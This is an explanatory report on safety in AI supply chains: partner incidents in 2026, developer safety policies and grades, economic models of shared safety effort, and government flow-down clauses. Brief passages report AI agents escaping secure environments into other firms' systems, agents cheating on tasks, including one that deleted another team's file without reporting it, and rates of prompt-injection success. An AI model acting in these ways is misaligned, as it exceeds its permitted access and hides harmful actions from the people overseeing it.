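# Safety requirements for AI development partners with unequal practices

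## The organisations behind an AI system and how far their safety practices differ

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations whose data, models, tools, tests or services go into one AI system. Few companies now build a system alone. One firm trains the model, others sell that firm data and computing power, another turns the model into a product, and a hospital, bank or ministry buys the product. These partners are not equally careful about safety. Some test each new model for dangerous abilities and publish the results, while others publish no safety process.

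A fault in one partner's work can affect the others, so buyers, regulators and the more careful partners have tried to hold the rest to safety requirements. They write safety duties into contracts, agree to use one partner's process for a joint project, rank firms on maturity scales, demand certificates and set deadlines for reporting incidents. Many of these tools come from software and defence, where large buyers have long dealt with suppliers whose practices vary. Whether they suit AI depends a good deal on who the partners are and how much their safety practices differ.

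### One product, several organisations

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a general language model. A second company, the app developer, fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case from two unrelated hospitals. The app therefore involves four organisations, not counting the cloud provider whose computers run it or the firms that prepared data for the original model.

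Upstream means nearer to the making of the underlying model, and downstream means nearer to the final user. The company that trained the language model is upstream of the app developer, and a doctor who reads the summaries is downstream of both. An organisation can also be both upstream and downstream. If one of the two hospitals also buys the app, it is upstream as a supplier of data and downstream as a customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes such double roles and loops as common, and so treats the chain as a network. Its list of roles includes chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor, model developers, application builders, public bodies that buy AI, and outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a developer's model or safety practices. Testing also carries risks. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation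 Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of supposedly secure environments and into other companies' systems.

Now suppose that a public health service buys the transcription app. The app developer is then the prime contractor, the firm that contracts directly with the buyer and answers to it for everyone below. The health service has no contract with the model developer or with the two hospitals. If it wants someone to check the hospitals' records for errors, it has to ask the app developer, which has to ask the hospitals. (A contract term that obliges each firm to pass the same duty on to its own suppliers is a flow-down.)

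The prime contractor may well be the weakest of the firms involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the firms which adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able than the firm that trained it, yet they customise it for the settings where harm happens. The developer knows how the model usually fails but not what it is used for, and the user, who does know, may never hear of those failures. The paper gives three reasons why such knowledge is not shared: firms keep it confidential, they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when two firms' components are combined and so belongs to neither firm.

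A buyer in that position can demand a result, such as no more than one wrong drug name in a thousand transcripts. It can also set a process requirement, such as a duty to test each new version on a fixed set of recordings, keep the records, have a clinician review the errors, and report serious ones. Patients care about results, so a buyer who can measure them cheaply should probably start there. But the cause of a bad result is hard to trace. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup rather than a Lego construction, because nobody can easily tell from the finished model which contribution produced which behaviour. If a target is missed, the health service learns that something is wrong, but the four organisations can still blame one another. An investigator can look for the cause in the records kept at each firm.

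### The failures of spring 2026

A series of security failures in March and April 2026 showed how far problems can spread between the organisations behind an AI system, although companies have confirmed only part of what happened.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services and typically download millions of times a day. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library to harvest login credentials. Defenders removed the code within hours of discovering it, but it had already reached a great many firms.

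One of them was Mercor, a three-year-old startup that recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed to Nolan that it had suffered a breach, that it was "one of thousands of companies" caught by the LiteLLM attack, and that an outside forensic investigation was under way. An extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and posted samples. According to unconfirmed reports, customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had also leaked. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims.

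Meta then reportedly stopped working with Mercor. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a machine-written summary of press coverage, in the OECD AI incident database entry *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*.

The last link concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and withheld from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since launch day, with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access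 to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed much less. The company said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment.

The only link between the Mythos access and the poisoned library is a Bloomberg report, repeated in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), that the group used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor. Anthropic's statement did not address this link, and without it the incidents are two separate supplier failures in one month. It is confirmed, however, that poisoned code in a free library reached a company that supplies three of the largest AI developers. A contract between Meta and Mercor, however strict, would not have bound the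 people who maintain the library.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, was unsurprised by the Mythos leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, so someone was bound to leak it. A calculation with invented numbers supports his point. If 50 organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking something, and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If 49 of them reduce their chance to 0.1 per cent, but the fiftieth is careless and has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.70 × 0.999⁴⁹, or about 33 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the careless firm, so further effort by the other 49 would barely reduce it.

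### Policies, grades and behaviour

How careless are the careless ones? For the companies that train large models there are three fairly good sources, and they measure different things.

The least demanding test of a company's safety practices is whether it has published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if the tests go badly. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, checks those twelve for nine elements, such as thresholds of dangerous capability, protection of the model against theft and conditions for halting development. Six policies contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft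 and the Emirati firm G42. Cohere's contains four. All twelve companies promise safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Even policies with the same elements define risk levels differently. OpenAI places a model that can help a novice create a known biological threat at its "High" level. Microsoft reserves "High" for help to somewhat more skilled people, and rates a model that significantly lowers the barrier for low-skilled people as "Critical". Two partners could therefore get the same result from the same test on the same model and label it differently. The policies' commitments also vary in firmness. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the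 risk, whereas xAI described procedures that it "may utilize".

A count of elements also goes out of date. METR's table lists conditions for halting development at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Seven months later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

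That index is the best-known outside grade. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven experts then graded the companies by domain on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F none. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta a D+ (1.32), and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, with Mistral scoring 0.33. Grades vary most on governance and accountability, from a B for Anthropic to an F for four of the nine. The reviewers chose their own weights, so differences in the second decimal mean little, but rounding does not explain the gap of more than two points between first and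 last. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Even the OpenAI agent would cheat on about eight in every thousand such tasks if its rate held in ordinary use.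 *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports Gray Swan's worry that the same conduct will occur where more is at stake.

For four developers the three measures can stand side by side.

| Developer | Policy elements, out of nine (METR, December 2025) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan, December 2026) |
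|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 6 | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The measures agree at the bottom, where xAI has the thinnest policy, the worst grade and a very high rate of cheating. They agree less on Google DeepMind, which has a complete policy and the third-best grade of the nine, but also the model with the worst result in the test. Two of its models differ more from each other than the better one differs from Grok. A downstream firm that picked a supplier by its policy or grade, and then took the cheapest model, could therefore get a model with almost any rate of cheating.

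Rankings change again with the hazard. Google's models did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Argon gave way in 2.3 per cent of cases and an open-weight model from Nvidia in 94.3 per cent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. This matters most to the firms least able to notice it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said that a company hosting an open model itself needs to know that reasonable conduct is built in, since no developer stands between the company and the model. Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. It sensibly keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data, but this means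 outsiders must take a fair amount on trust.

The three sources cover only companies that train models. They don't mention Mercor, the maintainers of LiteLLM, or the vendor through which outsiders reportedly reached Mythos. Size doesn't fully explain these omissions, since investors value Mercor at $10 billion. No comparable measure exists for data suppliers, integrators or toolmakers, and the small ones usually haven't published a policy.

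### How many organisations depend on a few suppliers

There are many of these unmeasured firms. Cen and colleagues started from 36 developers of large models, searched the web month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. Removing names that appeared fewer than three times and applying other filters left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

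They then counted the organisations within two supply links downstream of each large supplier, meaning its customers and its customers' customers. Google has 1,019, Amazon 1,018, Nvidia 1,017, Microsoft 952, Anthropic 924 and OpenAI 852. These groups overlap, since their sum exceeds the size of the entire network, so a typical downstream firm probably depends on several of the six suppliers. A bad update or a stolen credential at any of the six could reach more than 850 organisations in two steps, and so could a good safety practice.

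Cen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each company's share of the relationships in a given part of the network and adding up the squares. If sᵢ is the share of company i, the index is H = Σ sᵢ², and 1/H is the number of equally large companies that would produce the same figure. Among the 1,204 companies with links that involve AI models, H is 0.036, so the network is about as concentrated as if 28 equal firms made it up. The equivalent for chips and computing is 18 firms out of 740. Data is less concentrated, with an equivalent of 38 firms out of 559, and the best-connected tenth of companies holds 71 per cent of relationships, against 85 per cent for models. There are few enough important model developers that anyone who wants to spread a safety requirement could deal with them one by one, but the kind of supplier that failed in April 2026 is one of hundreds.

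These figures count publicly disclosed relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues think that concentration by revenue would probably be higher. The search is biased towards model developers and English-language sources, and it misses private deals. Within those limits, the data look sound. When the team checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. However, the filter removes organisations that hardly anyone writes about, and their safety practices are likely to be the hardest to discover.

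US federal agencies and the US military are among the organisations furthest downstream, so even a buyer with a great deal of money may have no direct contract with the firms where a fault begins. Whoever tries to raise standards across such a network, whether a ministry, a large developer or a legislature, has to decide which duties apply to whom. A company that hires lawyers to write training examples has no use for a protocol that tests a model's knowledge of biology, but it should have rules on stolen credentials and prompt reporting. The supplier, its customer or an outside body could check compliance, and each has different information and different reasons to overlook problems. Someone also has to pay for the checks. Mercor, which raised $350 million in a single round, can afford an auditor, but it is hard to see who would pay to check a free library maintained by volunteers if the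 companies that rely on its code will not.

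## How one partner's safety effort changes what the others do

A company that depends on LiteLLM benefits when somebody checks LiteLLM's code, and it benefits just as much if a competitor pays for the check. Economists call such a benefit a public good: one firm's use takes nothing from the others, and firms that did not pay are hard to exclude. The usual prediction is that firms will free ride, leaving the work to others, and too little will get done. The size of the shortfall, and which firms do too little, depend on how their separate efforts combine.

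### Least effort, total effort and best effort

Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can also combine in other ways. If xᵢ is the effort of firm i and X is the safety that all n firms enjoy, the three standard rules are:

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
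- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Keeping a secret is a weakest-link task. If five firms hold copies of a training dataset, its secrecy depends on the firm that guards it worst. Looking for a model's faults is closer to a total-effort task, because each extra tester finds some faults that the others missed. Repairing shared code is a best-shot task, because one good patch for LiteLLM protects everyone who installs it.

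Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, classify countries' safety work by whose effort it depends on. Common standards for safety assessment need many contributors. Basic monitoring has to reach the weakest jurisdiction, which makes it a weakest-link good. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified) is a best-shot good because it needs only one discoverer. They add that some safety advances also make models more capable, so the discoverer may prefer not to share them. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table by the economist Scott Barrett, in which weakest-link goods call for minimum standards that apply to everyone, while best-shot goods often call for an agreement on what to do and who pays.

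Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems that depend on the care of several programmers and administrators. Let P(X) be the probability that the system works, vᵢ what firm i gains if it does, and cᵢ the cost of a unit of effort. The firm's expected payoff is then

P(X)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

and it adds effort until the last unit brings in only what it costs.

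In an example with two firms, effort X produces reliability P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), and each unit of effort costs 1. The careful firm has 100 at stake and the careless one has 5. Working alone, a firm would stop at a reliability of 1 − c/v, where c is the cost per unit and v is the amount at stake. That is 0.99 for the careful firm and 0.80 for the careless one. If reliability depends on the firms' total effort, the careful firm does all the work and the system reaches 0.99. The careless firm does nothing because the system is already more reliable than the level at which it would stop alone. The result is the same under the best-shot rule, where only the greatest effort counts. Under the weakest-link rule, where only the least effort counts, the system reaches only 0.80, and the careful firm cuts its effort to match the careless firm's because doing more would not make the system more reliable.

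The firms' joint benefit would be highest if both worked up to a reliability of about 0.98. The careful firm would gain 15.7 from the change, after paying for its own extra effort, and the careless firm would lose 1.4. The careful firm could therefore pay for all of its partner's extra effort, which costs 2.4, and still gain more than 13. If it demands that effort without paying for it, the careless firm is worse off and has a reason to resist or to pretend to comply.

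Varian shows that if firms have equal stakes but different costs, adding a firm tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, because the new firm may be able to do the work at a lower cost. Adding a firm tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because the new firm may have the highest cost of taking care.

The weakest-link rule also allows many stable outcomes. In the example, any reliability from zero to 0.80 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its effort alone. If each expects the other to do little, both do little. Varian thinks that firms will naturally settle on the best of these outcomes, since both prefer it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) give some support for this optimism, confirming the prediction that people free ride least under the weakest-link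 rule and most under best shot. But their players moved in turn. When large groups choose at the same time in the laboratory, effort has often fallen to low levels, although experimenters disagree about how typical this is.

The right penalty also depends on how the partners' efforts combine. Varian finds that when safety depends on total effort, it is enough to make the firm that can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for everyone's losses. This doesn't work when safety depends on the weakest link, because partners who are sure of compensation have no reason to do their own share. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of care and only firms that fall short of it pay, works better. It also gives the firms a shared target among the many possible outcomes, which is a decent argument for process requirements in tasks such as guarding data.

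### Three firms and a leak

Few real chains follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Suppose three firms hold the same confidential data and each must prevent a leak. Two succeed with probability 0.99 and the third with probability 0.80. If their failures are independent, the probability that none of them leaks the data is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.784.

If one strong firm improves to 0.999, it cuts its risk to a tenth, but the chain rises only to 0.791, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. If the weak firm halves its risk by going from 0.80 to 0.90, the chain rises to 0.882, a gain of 9.8 points. Even if both other partners were perfect, the chain could not rise above 0.80 unless the weak firm improved.

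A point of reliability is worth only somewhat more at the weak firm, where it adds 0.98 points to the chain, than at a strong firm, where it adds 0.79. But the strong firms have only one point each left to gain, and the last point is usually the most expensive. Cornes (2007) uses the term "weaker link" for intermediate cases like this, in which the worst performer matters most but does not alone determine the outcome.

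In a chain, effort by one firm makes effort by the others more worthwhile. Once the weak firm reaches 0.90, an extra point at a strong firm adds 0.89 points to the chain instead of 0.79. Under total effort the opposite happens, because more work by one firm lets the others do less.

The firms' failures might instead be linked. In this example, the strong firms leak only when someone poisons a library that all three firms use, which happens 1 per cent of the time and makes the weak firm leak too. Each firm's success rate is the same as before, but the chain's is slightly higher, at 0.80, because the failures overlap. If one strong firm switches to a different library and never leaks again, the chain's rate stays at 0.80, because the poisoned code still makes the other two leak. Securing the shared library would raise the chain's rate to 0.808.

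Shared causes of failure do much more harm when firms act as one another's backup. Suppose the three firms inspect a model for a planted flaw, with the same success rates as before, and only one of them needs to find it. If they inspect independently, all three miss it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.20, or once in 50,000 cases. If they all use the same scanning tool, and the strong firms miss the flaw only when the tool can't detect it, all three miss it once in 100 cases. That is 500 times as often, and the increase would not be visible in any single firm's record.

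Independence must often be a bad assumption for AI, because so many organisations are within two links of the same six suppliers. The survey *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) makes the related point that AI agents built partly from the same components could have the same vulnerabilities. It found only six papers on how individually safe systems fail together that connect the research fields it compares.

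### How a weak rule can lower safety

In these examples each firm chooses its own effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum. Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, as the maker of the transcription app does. In the simplest version safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and the game runs as follows:

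1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer's share is δ.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level s₀, at a cost of c₀s₀².
4. The specialist sees s₀ and raises the level to s₁, at a cost of c₁(s₁ − s₀)².

The finished product earns r·s₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The payoffs are:

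- Developer: δ·r·s₁ − c₀s₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²

Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each further step costs more than the last. Either firm can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the partners split the revenue equally, then with no rule the developer takes safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product ends at 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, which is below the level the product already reaches, the specialist can no longer just add 0.25 whatever the developer has done. It has to make up any shortfall, so the developer can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to do all the work up to 0.49.

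| Rule, with an equal split of revenue | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but other minimums reduce safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the product's safety to exactly that minimum, so the worst choice cuts safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it carries on as before. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, although the developer can still shift much of the work to the specialist.

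In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the firms can renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The developer then takes 88 per cent of the revenue and brings the product to 0.245. The specialist brings it the rest of the way, again to 0.49, and makes no profit. They prove that for any division of revenue that gives each firm a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer's share is larger.

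They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired in these games too when they applied mainly to the specialist and required slightly less safety than the firms would have reached anyway. In their examples where only the specialist faced a rule, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist.

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without a regulator, they don't agree to this because the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. If the developer trusted that promise and went to 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its word but 0.31 by adding only 0.25 to safety. The developer would then earn 0.13, less than it did at the start, so it does not take the risk. A legal minimum for both firms makes the promise believable, and an enforceable contract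 might do the same.

Stronger duties help both firms only up to a point. In the same example, minimums of 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the specialist give them the same profits as no rule, and minimums of 1 and 2 reduce those profits to zero. The model leaves out fixed compliance costs, which burden small firms most, so stronger duties probably stop helping small firms at a lower level than the model predicts.

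### What changes when the downstream firms compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. Tsoy models one provider of a language model and at least two competing firms that use it. The example is travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings.

The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the agencies choose how much to sell, which determines their prices. Only the agencies face fines or lost reputation after an accident, such as a chatbot misleading a customer. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them more for access.

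An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the agency's own. The constant a covers the costs that remain even with perfect training, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β says how quickly extra data reduce that penalty. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suit the agency's work less well than its own.

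Tsoy finds that each agency has a target for the total data it and the provider contribute, and adds only what the provider doesn't. If the target is worth 1,000 examples and the provider's data are worth 400, the agency collects 600. If the provider's contribution rises to 500, the agency cuts its own to 500, and its customers are no safer. The total rises only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds 1,000. That can happen when there are many agencies, because the provider can then earn a higher fee from each of them with a single investment.

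Competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates alone. Fiercer competition does not always help, because it also shrinks the profits that pay for safety. The provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each token, the small unit of text that a language model processes.

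A minimum for the agencies never lowers safety in this model. A minimum below their target changes nothing, and one above it makes them do more. Laufer and colleagues get a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their using a simple cost curve and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The deciding factor seems to be what the downstream firm does without regulation. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount and starts filling gaps only when the law requires it. Tsoy's agencies fill gaps from the beginning, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to save money.

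If the minimum safety requirement for the provider is below the agencies' own target, the agencies cut back their safety effort in response, so the rule changes who pays without making any chatbot safer. It can still raise the industry's profits, because the provider does once what every agency would otherwise do separately. Agencies that run an open-weight model lose this benefit and generally end up with less total investment in safety.

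Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's effort changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the economics of accident law that where several parties can reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Its example is a human supervisor who is held responsible for approving an AI system's last step, while the designer of the faulty memory component is not held responsible. The two positions are compatible because in Tsoy's extension the provider and each agency bargain over both the fee and the agency's safety work, so they can take every cost into account. The accident-law argument looks stronger for LiteLLM, whose maintainers negotiate with hardly any of the firms that use their code.

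### One measure of safety, and effort that everyone can see

Neither paper fits its model to data from real firms, so the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simple version of Laufer and colleagues' game, and in most of Tsoy's analysis, safety is one quantity that a downstream firm can add to. This is reasonable for some faults, such as a rude model that an app developer can train to be polite. But the developer can't retrieve a dataset that its supplier has already leaked, however much it spends, so the weakest-link rule still applies to tasks like protecting data.

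Tsoy considers several safety properties at once and finds that the results hold for each, but this assumes that the costs add up and that work on one property does not affect another. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, making an upstream model fair by one definition changed the trade-off between performance and fairness in the models built on it, even when the downstream firm used another definition. They also point out that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse a choice made upstream. A legal minimum for a single score also gives firms an incentive to improve whatever raises that score at the lowest cost. One score may reveal little about another: Google's models resisted prompt injection best but included the model with the worst cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

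In both models, firms can also see what happened earlier in the chain. This matters most for the argument about topping up. Without a rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what came before, so it needs no information, but to meet a minimum of 0.49 it has to know how much is missing. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests because the agencies recognise a safer model and pay more for it. If they could not tell the difference, the provider would have little reason to spend anything.

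A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not anyone further up the supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues show that even explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. Firms also can't see each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link good when each participant knows only its own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

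More openness can reduce effort as well as increase it. Varian compares firms that choose their effort simultaneously with firms that choose in turn and can watch each other. Under the weakest-link rule, watching helps because the later firm will match the earlier one as far as its own stake justifies, so they reach the best of the possible outcomes. Under total effort, it can do harm. If a firm with 100 at stake moves before a partner with 80 at stake, then under the earlier formula for reliability the first firm does best to do nothing, because it knows that its partner will step in. Reliability drops only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.9875, but the firm with less to lose does all the work. A developer that publishes its safety work could therefore draw more care from partners who guard the same secret and less from partners who test the same model.

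Both models assume that the regulator can enforce its minimum, and Tsoy explicitly limits the analysis to everyday errors, excluding catastrophes. The three-firm calculation also leaves out attackers, since it treats leaks as accidents. A thief who can choose a target will go to the firm with the success rate of 0.80, so the strong firms' extra care protects the shared data even less than calculated.

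## How safety duties are passed down a chain of contracts

A buyer that wants its safety duties to reach the maker of a model usually relies on a flow-down clause, which each firm copies into its contract with the next. The duties are said to flow "down" because lawyers picture the buyer at the top of the chain, even though they pass upstream through the AI supply chain.

### The parts of a flow-down clause

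The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has a confidentiality clause from 2009 that shows the device at its simplest. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, reprints it. The contractor must keep the government's information secret, share it only with employees who need it, and report a suspected breach in writing. Anyone who drafts such a clause has six things to settle, and the 2009 text leaves two of them open:

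- What triggers the clause: GSA's contracting officers insert it when a service may require access to sensitive information.
- Which duties pass down: all of them, since the contractor must put "the substance of this clause" into its own agreements.
- Which suppliers receive them: every consultant and subcontractor, whatever their work.
- What proof the buyer accepts: the clause has no rule.
- Which document prevails if the clause conflicts with a supplier's own terms: again there is no rule.
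- What happens on breach: GSA may end the contract for cause, meaning through the contractor's fault.

The two gaps do little harm when the subcontractor is a consultant who signs whatever terms the contractor provides, but a company that buys access to a large language model signs the developer's terms instead.

### Privity and the firm in the middle

Privity is the direct contractual relation that a firm usually needs to enforce a contract term against another firm. Without it, the firm that started a flow-down may be unable to enforce the duty further down the chain, as an English case about tyres shows. Dunlop sold tyres to a dealer, Dew & Co., which promised not to sell them below list price and to obtain the same promise from its trade customers. Dew obtained it from the department store Selfridge, which agreed to pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold too cheaply. Selfridge undercut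 the price anyway, and Dunlop sued. In 1915 the House of Lords rejected the claim because Dunlop had no contract with Selfridge and had given it nothing in return for the promise.

Legislators and judges have since loosened the rule. English law has let outsiders enforce some contract terms since 1999, and American courts hear claims from people whom a contract was meant to benefit. But suppliers' standard terms often exclude such rights, so claims are still mostly made one contract at a time, with the buyer claiming against the prime contractor, the prime contractor against its supplier, and so on. Enforcement stops at any firm that goes bankrupt, forgets to include the clause, or is unwilling to sue its most important supplier.

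The prime contractor is in the worst position in this chain. Liability for breach of contract does not usually depend on fault. A builder who promises a dry roof is in breach if the roof leaks, even if the builder chose the roofer carefully. A prime contractor that promises GSA how a model developer will behave takes on the same kind of risk, and it can recover from the developer only what the developer's contract allows.

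### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001, on safeguarding government data in AI systems, went through three versions in 2026. GSA set out the first in March in a nine-page draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and published the second on 17 June. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, quotes much of the second version word for word in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The third version has been in force since 19 October. It is a class deviation, a policy that GSA's contracting officers must follow until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised another round of public comment before it issues a regulation.

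| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model will process government data | A language model is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Firms covered | Every outside provider of the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running AI |
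| Checks on suppliers | No method given | Due diligence, shown by flow-down or attestation | Best efforts at due diligence, shown by flow-downs, attestations and existing audit or certification material |
| Contractor's notice of non-compliance | None | Within 72 hours, for any known lapse | Within 72 hours, for a material violation |
| Notice of a planned material change | 30 days ahead | 30 days ahead | 30 days ahead, with a separate rule for models that a developer retires |
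| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage set contract by contract | 25 per cent of the affected order |

In March, GSA defined a Service Provider as any entity that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract, and it made the contractor responsible for every such firm's compliance. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) notes that the clause was not a mandatory flow-down. A contractor would therefore have answered for firms that might never have seen the clause. The parties could renegotiate the paragraphs on intellectual property, privacy and change notices for a particular order, but not the one on responsibility.

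Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes four companion clauses in the June draft, one each for the model's developer, the operator of the system, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the service provider. The draft required the contractor to name every firm in those roles within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set another date.

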